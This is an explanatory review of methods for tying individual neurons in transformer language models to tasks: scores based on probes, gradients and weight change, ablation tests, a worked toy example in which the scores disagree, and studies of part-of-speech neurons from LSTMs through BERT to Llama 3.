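# Finding the neurons behind a task in transformer language models

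## What a neuron is and how it can be tied to a task

Transformer language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training sets their weights, often billions of them, without labeling which weights serve which ability. Interpretability research studies how these models work internally, and one branch of it tries to trace abilities to neurons, small units that each produce one number per token. Researchers have reported sets of neurons for parts of speech, verb agreement, single languages, sentiment and addition.

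Researchers usually tie neurons to a task in two steps. They rank neurons by a score computed on a dataset, then intervene on the top-ranked ones and check whether the model's behaviour changes. There are several methods for each step, and they can identify different neurons. This matters when testing whether a set found on one dataset also applies to other inputs, tasks or models.

### The feed-forward layer

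Inside a transformer each token has a vector of d numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer first applies attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately. Many papers call the feed-forward layer the MLP or FFN. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward layer computes

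FFN(x) = f(xK + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the incoming vector, and K is a matrix that expands it from d numbers to dₘ numbers, where dₘ is larger than d. The function f is nonlinear and acts on each of the dₘ numbers separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. V is a matrix that reduces the result to d numbers, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, or biases. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, dₘ is four times d and the feed-forward layer holds roughly two-thirds of each transformer layer's parameters.

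A neuron is one of the dₘ hidden units. Its activation, hᵢ, is the number that comes out of f, before the multiplication by V. If vᵢ stands for row i of V, the layer's output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + b₂

A neuron has one set of input weights (column i of K), which determine the patterns it responds to, and one output vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, count 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or 14,336 per layer.

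Llama, OLMo and Gemma, among other current model families, use a gated version of the layer. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) gives it, without biases, in a form equivalent to

FFN(x) = (f(xG) ∘ xK)V

where G is a further matrix and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The neuron's activation is now the product of a gate and a linear input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) accordingly describes each gated neuron by three weight vectors, for the gate, the input and the output. The linear input can have either sign, so a gated neuron can have a large negative activation and subtract its output vector as readily as add it. "Active" and "positive" then stop meaning the same thing, which is worth remembering with any score that counts how often a neuron exceeds zero.

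### Neurons and representation dimensions

Some papers instead use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that a whole layer outputs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, note this usage in several earlier studies. "Representation dimension" is a clearer name for such a coordinate. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, make the same distinction, reserving "neuron" for a value that has just passed through an elementwise nonlinearity and calling everything else a "unit" or "dimension". *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can refer to a dimension of any activation, but it too uses the word only for the hidden units of the feed-forward layer.

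There is a mathematical reason for preferring the hidden units. Suppose the layer had no nonlinearity. It would then collapse into a single linear map plus a constant, and one could rotate the hidden vector by any rotation O, undo the rotation inside the next matrix, and leave the output untouched:

xKV = (xKO)(O⁻¹V)

Without an elementwise function between layers, one could rotate a layer's hidden vector and undo the rotation in the next layer. The network would compute the same thing with different hidden units, so no individual unit would be special. With an elementwise function such as ReLU, the rotation can change the result. Applied directly to the hidden vector (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that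 its axes are part of the computation. This somewhat encourages features (properties of the input that the model represents) to line up with the axes.

A privileged basis only encourages features to align with its axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which uses the word "neuron" only for privileged bases, notes that features often fail to align even there, and that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The choice of unit still matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for one behaviour, on a benchmark where the model must match a verb to its subject. Using the same model and sentences, they found that circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of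 the feed-forward layer's output. They suspect this is because the neuron basis is privileged.

Representation dimensions are not entirely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on the residual streams of 12 models. They matched each coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in another, measured the correlation on held-out sentences, and did the same after randomly rotating the axes. The average correlation was slightly higher with the original axes (0.27) than with rotated ones (0.25), and the gap appeared in all 12 model pairs. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes. They call the axes "partially canonical". The gap was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. One possible source they mention is the Adam optimiser, which scales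 the update of each weight separately. Older findings about representation dimensions therefore deserve some credit, but these dimensions are not neurons, and we should not expect a list of dimensions to match a list of neurons.

### Ways of adapting a model

Many claims about neurons concern a model before and after someone adapts it to a task. Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on new data, changing some or all of its weights. Adapters are small networks inserted between the existing parts of each layer, and training changes only these networks. Bias-only tuning, or BitFit, adjusts only the constant offsets such as b₁ and b₂. Recent models such as Llama mostly have no biases, so BitFit mainly applies to older architectures. Prompt tuning puts a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

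Adapters, BitFit and prompt tuning leave K and V unchanged, so neuron 300 in layer 7, for example, keeps the same input weights and output vector, and one can directly compare its activations before and after tuning. Full fine-tuning can change those weights, so the neuron with the same number may no longer have the same function.

### Scores from association

The simplest scores measure how closely a neuron's activation is associated with a label, such as "this sentence is positive" or "this word is a noun". A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the label from the activations, usually using a weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its learned weight. If the activations have comparable scales, researchers can rank neurons by the size of wᵢ. Training normally includes a penalty on large weights, and the kind of penalty affects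 the ranking. A penalty on absolute values (L1) pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of neurons, while a penalty on squares (L2) tends to spread the weight over neurons that carry the same information.

A threshold score needs no trained probe. It treats one neuron as a classifier that predicts "yes" whenever the activation exceeds a cut-off, such as its average over the training data, and measures how often the prediction is correct. The predictivity score of Wang and colleagues is an example. Firing frequency, the share of tokens on which the activation exceeds zero, is an even cruder measure. It can be compared between, for example, French and German text.

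All of these can pick out neurons that the model doesn't use or could easily do without. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), an L1 probe selected between 53 and 92 units that distinguished machine-written from human text. Detection accuracy was then measured with a second probe that takes all 9,216 units as input. Replacing the selected units with their average values lowered this accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of six text generators, about as little as removing random units, and by 1.06 points for the sixth. The experiment shows that many other units carry the same information, but not what BERT itself does with any of them.

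### Scores from gradients

Gradient scores use a number m that summarises the model's answer. This is most often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. The gradient ∂m/∂hᵢ is the rate at which m changes when neuron i's activation, hᵢ, changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes this rate for every neuron.

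Activation times gradient multiplies the two numbers:

hᵢ × ∂m/∂hᵢ

The product estimates how much m would fall if the activation went to zero. Shilov and colleagues take its absolute value and use the log-probability of the model's top prediction as m. The method needs no second input, so it suits large collections of ordinary text.

Attribution patching does need one. It works on a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one relevant respect and call for different answers, and multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations:

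(hᵢ′ − hᵢ) × ∂m/∂hᵢ

where hᵢ′ is the activation on the other input. The score estimates what would happen to m if one put the other input's activation in place of the original. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, scored neurons this way on 46 tasks, with pairs such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron that is equally active on both inputs gets a score of zero, however strongly it pushes the answer.

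The exact version of the measurement, activation patching, swaps the value and reruns the model once per neuron. That is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers use the estimate, which can be poor. For the connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. *AtP* (2024) found that the method misses important components when attention has saturated, so that its gradient is nearly zero, or when large positive and negative effects cancel.

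More recently Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the nonlinear computation downstream of the patched component. Earlier repairs had looked at curvature in the component itself, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and practically uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, which for a single neuron is

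½ × (hᵢ′ − hᵢ)² × ∂²m/∂hᵢ²

If this term is about as large as the first-order estimate, the estimate is suspect. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The errors also seem to be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error, which is a reason to measure a few components exactly.

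Integrated gradients deal with curvature by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline value bᵢ to the actual activation:

(hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂hᵢ [at bᵢ + α(hᵢ − bᵢ)] dα

Suppose m rises with h up to h = 1 and is flat afterwards, and the neuron's activation is 3. The gradient at 3 is zero, so activation times gradient gives zero, although turning the neuron off would lower m by 1. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is ⅓, and 3 × ⅓ gives the correct 1. This method takes one backward pass per step of the path, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps. They took the baseline from the contrasting input when they had minimal pairs and used zero otherwise. They also tried relevance patching, a variant that replaces the nonlinear operations with linear stand-ins before taking the gradient and so needs only one pass.

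### Scores from weight change

When someone has fine-tuned a model, one can skip activations and compare weights. *Let's Focus on Neuron* (2024) takes a row of a weight matrix as its neuron and computes the cosine similarity between the row before and after fine-tuning,

S = (w_before · w_after) / (‖w_before‖ × ‖w_after‖)

and selects the rows with the lowest similarity. Cosine similarity registers only a change of direction, so a row that doubles in length and otherwise stays put counts as unchanged. The score also misses neurons whose own weights barely move but whose inputs change because earlier layers have. And a large change in weights may have no effect on the task. After prompt tuning the score is useless, since no weight inside the model has moved.

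### Interfering with neurons

Each score yields a list of candidate neurons, which are usually checked by ablation, that is, by replacing a neuron's activation and rerunning the model. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish four replacements. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation takes the value from another input, typically the other half of a minimal pair. The fourth kind takes the value from a run with random noise added to the input; Wang and colleagues instead add noise directly to the activations. Zero ablation and noise can put the network into states that never occur in normal use. When this happens, performance may drop more because the state is unusual than because the neuron's information is lost. Resample ablation is less disruptive, but it removes only the information that differs between the two inputs.

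A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. Removing any large set does some harm, so the comparison needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, draw a random set of the same size and type from outside the circuit and define

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

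A group of neurons can be necessary for a task even when no single neuron in it is. In one group that Shilov and colleagues examined, removing any one neuron did almost no damage, but removing several at once began to change the predictions. Later parts of the network can also compensate for a missing part. If removing a neuron does little damage, that is therefore weak evidence that the neuron had no role.

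Sufficiency runs the other way: the experimenter keeps the candidate neurons, removes the others in a stated scope, and looks for the behaviour to survive. Arora and colleagues express it as faithfulness,

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the intact model − m with everything ablated)

which is 1 for a perfect circuit. The scope matters a great deal. Keeping six neurons and removing all others in six layers is a much weaker test than removing all others in the model, since the remaining layers and all the attention heads go on working. If the six layers contributed nothing to the answer in the first place, any six neurons would pass. Shilov and colleagues guard against this with a further test, in which they remove nearly all the neurons in the chosen layers, candidates included, and require that the prediction change substantially.

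Specificity means that removing the neurons harms the target task much more than other tasks. Neurons that every task needs are necessary for the target task but not specific to it. *CRANE* (2026) counts a set of neurons as language-specific only if intervening on it damages one language disproportionately; a correlation between activation and language is not enough. Li and Subramani measure specificity as the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. Across six tasks and five models, the difference was 29.4 percentage points for circuits made of neurons and 0.7 points for circuits made of attention heads and entire feed-forward layers, using the same attribution method. The one exception was the task of identifying which person in a sentence received an object, where ablating the neuron circuit did not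 change accuracy.

### An example in which the scores disagree

Take a tiny model with three neurons that has to choose between "is" and "are". Let m be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", so that a positive m means the model answers "are", and let

m = 3h₁ + 0h₂ + h₃ − 3.5

For a singular subject, the activations are (0.4, 0, 2) and m is −0.3. For a plural subject, they are (0.6, 1, 2) and m is +0.3. The model is correct in both cases.

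| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, singular input | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation, plural input | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient of m | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient, plural input | 1.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Attribution patching, singular to plural | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| m on the plural input after zero ablation | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| m on the plural input with the singular value | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

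A probe with a penalty on its weights puts most of the weight on h₂, because h₂ changes most between the two inputs and can therefore separate them with the least weight. h₂ gets five times the weight of h₁ under an L2 penalty and all the weight under an L1 penalty. Firing frequency also selects h₂, because it is the only neuron that goes from silent to active. Yet h₂ has no influence on the answer. A threshold score does slightly better, giving both h₁ and h₂ a perfect score.

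Activation times gradient on the plural input ranks h₃ first, with 2.0 against 1.8 for h₁. But h₃ contributes the same amount on both inputs, so it cannot make the model switch from "is" to "are". Attribution patching gives h₁ a score of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is exactly the difference between the two values of m, and gives the other neurons zero. Because the toy model is linear, averaging the gradients has no effect, so integrated gradients give the same scores as attribution patching if the baseline is the singular input and the same scores as activation times gradient if the baseline is zero.

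Ablation alone doesn't show which neurons the task depends on either, because the result varies with the replacement value. Setting h₃ to zero changes m to −1.7 and makes the answer to the plural input wrong, so zero ablation would seem to confirm the choice of h₃ by activation times gradient. But giving h₃ its value from the singular input changes nothing, while the same swap on h₁ flips the answer. The replacement value also affects tests of sufficiency. Keeping h₁ and holding the other two neurons at their averages gives a faithfulness of 1 on the plural input, but this falls to 1.8/3.8, or about 0.47, if the other two are set to zero.

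This kind of disagreement also occurs in full-sized models. Li and Subramani used two gradient-based methods to extract neuron circuits for the same task, and the two lists had an average overlap of 0.16 (shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list).

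## Neurons for parts of speech and word forms

Several early attempts to link single units of a language model to a task dealt with grammar. Linguists had already labeled the words in large text collections with parts of speech (such as noun, verb and determiner) and word forms (such as tense, number and gender), so researchers could look for units that tracked those labels. The models they studied are small and old by today's standards, but researchers still use their procedure, and the objections to it still apply. Most of these studies rank representation dimensions, the coordinates of the vector that a layer outputs, and call them neurons.

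### Linguistic correlation analysis

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, proposed ranking units by the weights of a probe and called the procedure linguistic correlation analysis. They applied it to LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before transformers, which they had trained either to translate or to predict the next word. They ran 20,000 tagged sentences through a trained network and recorded the vector zᵢ for every word i. In the translation models this vector had 2,000 dimensions. They then trained a linear probe that gives label l the probability

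P(l | zᵢ) = exp(θₗ · zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · zᵢ)

where θₗ holds one weight per dimension for label l and the sum runs over all labels. Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two terms penalize the absolute values (L1) and squares (L2) of the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties.

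The penalties strongly affect the ranking when several dimensions carry the same information. Suppose ten dimensions hold identical copies of a signal, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on it. The L2 penalty is lowest when each copy gets a weight of 0.1, which gives a penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, compared with 1 if a single copy gets all the weight. All ten copies then rank below a dimension that carries a different, weaker signal but has a weight of 0.3. The L1 penalty is 1 however the probe divides the weight, so the probe can put all of it on one copy, and the other nine can drop out of the ranking. Elastic net, a compromise that combines both penalties, keeps groups of correlated dimensions while pushing most irrelevant weights towards zero.

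Dalvi and colleagues set the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties, λ₁ and λ₂, to 0.00001 each, which lowered the probe's accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%. Accuracy was more sensitive to the L1 penalty. At a strength of 0.01, the L1 penalty alone cut accuracy to 48%, whereas an equally strong L2 penalty left it at 91%.

To rank the dimensions, they sorted each label's weights by absolute size and took the dimensions with the largest weights that together made up a small percentage of that label's total. They pooled these dimensions across labels, then repeatedly raised the percentage and added the newly qualifying dimensions to the end of the ranking until every dimension had a place. To test the ranking, they set all but the top or bottom dimensions to zero and ran the same probe again. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy was 93.5% with all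 dimensions, 69.8% with only the top tenth and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth.

The gap narrowed sharply when Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe on each subset. The top tenth then reached 89.1%, and the bottom tenth, the 200 dimensions ranked last, still reached 80.6%. A simple baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag is right 91.6% of the time. The full probe beat this baseline by only two points, and did worse in two of the twelve combinations of model, language and tag set, so much of what it picked up may have been the identity of each word.

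Dalvi and colleagues counted the dimensions that held a quarter of each label's weight. They found several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for end-of-sentence marks and words like "where" and "when", and a couple for the names of months. Some dimensions were easy to interpret. One had large positive values on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and large negative values on past forms such as "misappropriated". The dimension for months was less clear-cut, as the ten words with its highest values included "presidential".

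### The smallest set that keeps the accuracy

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, took the method to transformers. They studied BERT and XLNet, two transformers from 2018 and 2019, as well as the recurrent model ELMo and a transformer version of it. For each word they joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector, so that dimensions from different layers competed in a single probe. They also replaced the manual choice of penalties with a search for the pair that maximises

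S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_none − A_λ)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies with only the top and bottom 20% of dimensions, respectively. A_none is its accuracy without penalties, and A_λ is its accuracy with them. The search therefore favours penalties that separate useful from useless dimensions without reducing accuracy much.

To find a minimal set, they trained a probe on all dimensions, ranked the dimensions, and trained a new probe on the top 1%. They then added 1% at a time until the new probe came within half a percentage point of the original. The table gives the number of dimensions this took. Semantic tags mark meanings such as "location" or "event", and chunking divides a sentence into phrases. CCG tags describe how each word combines with its neighbours, which requires nearly a full analysis of the sentence.

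| | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG tags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Loosening the tolerance to two points reduced the set for parts of speech in BERT to 250 dimensions. These sets are minimal only in that fewer dimensions from the same ranking did worse. A different set of 400 dimensions might do equally well, and for complex labels the ranking made little difference. When Durrani and colleagues zeroed all but 20% of BERT's dimensions, the probe for CCG tags was 75% accurate with the top 20% and 71% accurate with a random 20%. For parts of speech, it was 90% accurate with the top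 20% and 28% accurate with a random 20%.

Within each task they saw the same contrast as in the LSTMs. Interjections, the word "to" and comparisons of the type "as tall as you" needed few dimensions, while plural proper nouns, names of organisations and the beginnings of verb phrases needed many. XLNet tended to have separate dimensions for separate labels, whereas in the other models many labels shared the same dimensions. In most of the models, the dimensions for parts of speech came mainly from lower layers and those for CCG tags from higher ones, but BERT's were spread over all layers. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), other probing work on early transformers found word forms in the lower layers and syntax in the middle ones.

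A simpler explanation for some of the concentrated labels is that the probe recognises individual words. Only one word has the tag "to", so a probe can predict that tag by recognising the word, without using any grammar. To measure how much their probes memorised, Durrani and colleagues gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity was 14 points with all dimensions and 32 with the selected 400, so the smaller probe memorised less. But the smaller probe was 96% accurate on the real tags, so it still predicted about 64% of the random ones correctly.

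### Selecting dimensions by performance

When dimensions are ranked by weights, redundant dimensions can lower each other's rank or drop each other from the ranking, as shown above. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, instead ranked dimensions by how much they improve a probe's predictions. The obvious way to do this is a greedy search, which picks the best single dimension, then the one that helps most in combination with it, and so on. Choosing 50 of 768 dimensions this way would mean training some 38,000 probes for one property of one language.

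They avoided the retraining by modelling the vectors themselves. For each value v of an attribute, such as past or present for tense, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the vectors h of words with that value, with a mean μᵥ and a covariance matrix Sᵥ. Bayes' rule then turns the distributions into a probe:

p(v | h) ∝ p(v) × N(h; μᵥ, Sᵥ)

where p(v) is how often the value occurs and N is the Gaussian density. A Gaussian has the convenient property that its distribution over a subset of dimensions is again a Gaussian, whose mean and covariance one gets by deleting the other entries from μᵥ and Sᵥ. One fit therefore yields a probe for every subset, and the greedy search only has to compare how much probability each of these probes gives to the correct values in held-out text. The covariances let the search take redundancy into account, because a copy of an already chosen dimension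 adds nothing. And since each value has its own covariance, the probe can also exploit a dimension whose average is the same for past and present but whose spread differs.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to 36 languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every context. About 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions captured most of the information their probe could find about an attribute, compared with about 10 in fastText. Two fastText dimensions removed at least 31% of the uncertainty about an attribute on average, roughly twice as much as two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the difference shrank to five percentage points. They preferred measuring the reduction in uncertainty to measuring accuracy because accuracy can mislead. On Latin, their probe was right about 65% of the time, but always guessing the most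 common value was equally accurate.

The weak point is the assumption that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. For some attributes, the estimated information began to fall as the search added dimensions, although the true amount cannot fall. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms that the Gaussian model deteriorates in these cases. It also reports that probes without this assumption do far better on large sets of dimensions, so a figure such as 35 depends partly on the probe used.

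### Separating the ranking from the probe

All three studies judged a ranking with the same kind of probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this mixes the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. Accuracy depends on both, so a high or low score may reflect the probe rather than the choice of dimensions.

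For comparison they introduced a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. It takes the average vector q(z) of all words with attribute value z and scores the dimensions by

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the absolute value applies to each dimension separately. For an attribute with two values, such as singular and plural, the score is just the difference between the two averages. There is nothing to train.

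They then compared seven rankings of the dimensions: those by linear probe, Gaussian probe and Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random order. They gave the top k dimensions of each ranking to both a linear and a Gaussian probe. The tests covered nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT, which made 156 cases because not every language has every attribute. In almost half of them, all three original rankings did better than the random order and all three reversed rankings did worse, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could outweigh the choice of dimensions. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with random or even reversed dimensions beat the linear probe with the dimensions it had ranked highest, and sometimes the linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way.

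Memorisation helps to explain the Gaussian probe's successes. Its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in all 156 cases once the sets were large enough, and most part-of-speech cases were in the group where it won. Many part-of-speech labels, such as pronouns and determiners, cover a short list of words that a probe can memorise. The Gaussian probe's failures came from attributes with few or no informative dimensions that follow a Gaussian distribution. Yet its ranking was good for small sets, and the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's first few dimensions than with its own.

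Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, showed that high probe accuracy is weak evidence that a method has found the right neurons. An unpenalised linear probe for parts of speech in BERT was 92% accurate with 100 randomly chosen dimensions, and 95% to 98% accurate with 100 dimensions chosen by any of four ranking methods. Because the right neurons are unknown, they proposed judging a method by how much its top dimensions overlap with those of other methods. Of the six methods compared, Probeless overlapped most with the rest. Its highest overlap was 66%, with the elastic-net probe. The L2 probe never shared more than 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian probe overlapped very little with nearly all the others, though still more than a random list would.

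Agreement between methods is limited evidence, because methods can share a bias. Three of the six methods were the same linear probe with different penalties, which puts the Gaussian probe at a disadvantage. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby". Their comparison is more informative about the penalties. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, two successors of BERT, the L2 ranking agreed with the consensus much better than the L1 ranking. Fan and colleagues suspect that the dimensions in these layers are highly correlated, in which case an L1 penalty would drop many useful ones.

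### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov also object that, even if the ranking is perfect, the model may never use the information a probe finds. A probe can show that a vector encodes tense, meaning that the tense can be recovered from it. Testing whether the model uses the tense requires changing the dimensions inside the model and looking at its output.

They first set dimensions to zero. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the predicted words. After they zeroed 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but most were meaningless punctuation, and reversed rankings sometimes seemed better than the originals. They concluded that they could not distinguish between the rankings by zeroing dimensions. Zero is also an odd choice for this purpose, since it need not be closer to the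 typical value for past tense than to the one for present tense.

Their alternative was to push the vector from one value towards the other. To turn a word with value z into one with value z′, they changed each of the top k dimensions to

h + α × (q(z′) − q(z))

where α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest. They counted a result as a success if the model predicted the same dictionary word in a different form. If "makes" became "made" in an experiment on tense, this was a success, but "make" or "prepared" was not. The difference from zeroing was large. In an experiment on Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the first 50 dimensions of the Probeless ranking produced errors in 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions were successes by this definition. Zeroing 50 dimensions of the same ranking produced 1% errors and no successes.

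The table shows the success rate at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of shifted dimensions in brackets.

| Attribute | Layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
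| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which often looked best with probes, did worst in eight of the nine rows. Probeless usually needed the fewest dimensions to do well, but it also caused more errors of other kinds, so some of its dimensions also serve other purposes. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

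Their evidence for this distinction is stronger than their evidence for Probeless. The shift moves every dimension in proportion to the difference between the averages, and Probeless ranks the dimensions by that same difference, so for a given number of dimensions it tends to select the ones that the experiment moves furthest. This is a milder version of a problem they found in earlier work, where the ranking method resembled the test used to evaluate it. They also didn't hide any words from the model. The input included "makes", and BERT only had to reproduce it. The experiment shows that later layers read the tense from these dimensions when repeating a word, which is easier than working out the right tense from the context.

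The rankings also give early evidence on whether the same dimensions matter across languages. For grammatical number, the top 100 Probeless dimensions in Spanish and French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. The linear ranking was less consistent across languages, and the Gaussian ranking was rarely consistent. Part of the overlap could be an artefact, because Probeless doesn't divide by a dimension's normal range, so a dimension with large values everywhere can score highly for many attributes.

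### What a ranking of dimensions leaves open

In BERT's base version, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron can add to all 768 dimensions of the layer's output. Attention heads and earlier layers write to the same dimensions. Even if 400 dimensions are enough for a probe to predict parts of speech, that doesn't show how many neurons produced the information. Zeroing one dimension removes a small part of what thousands of neurons contribute and leaves the rest in place.

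The ranking also depends on the axes. If all the vectors were rotated, a linear probe with only an L2 penalty would reach the same accuracy with different weights. The axes are more likely to be meaningful in the LSTMs that Dalvi and colleagues studied than in BERT, because each LSTM hidden unit passes through its own nonlinearity. De Varda and colleagues found that the axes of a transformer's layer output are only partially canonical, so the same index will usually mean something else in a different model. A pattern, such as months needing fewer dimensions than nouns, may still carry over to other models.

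### Parts of speech in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for part-of-speech units inside the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B. They studied the part of speech of the next word, which the model has to predict, whereas the earlier analysis studied that of a word the model had already read. Each of their units is the linear input of a gated neuron, before multiplication by the gate. Setting this input to zero makes the product zero, which disables the whole neuron.

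They took unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus and kept those for which ten completions by GPT-4o-mini all began with the same part of speech as the original text. This left a clear answer in each case. From these they sampled 2,000 sentences that continue with a noun, 2,000 with a verb, 500 with an adjective and 300 with an adverb. On half of them they computed integrated gradients in ten steps, and for each sentence they kept the top 5% of units in every layer. They then picked the 100 units per layer that appeared most often for each part of speech. A unit that matters for every next word would also pass this filter, so they compared its four counts O with the counts E expected from the mix of sentences,

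χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

and kept only units with a statistically significant difference. This left 5,228 units, or 1.1% of the total.

To check the selection, they recorded which of the chosen units were among the top 5% for each sentence in the other half and trained a classifier to predict the part of speech from this pattern. Its accuracy averaged 84% across layers, rising from 73% in the first five layers to 92% in the last five. Always guessing "noun" would be right about 42% of the time. The result is less surprising than it looks because the gradients start from the word the model has predicted, so the pattern of high scores already depends on the answer, especially in the last layers.

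The ablation is better evidence. When Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled the selected units, the predicted word's part of speech changed in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random units in each layer.

| Original next word | Changed without selected units | Changed without random units |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
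| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

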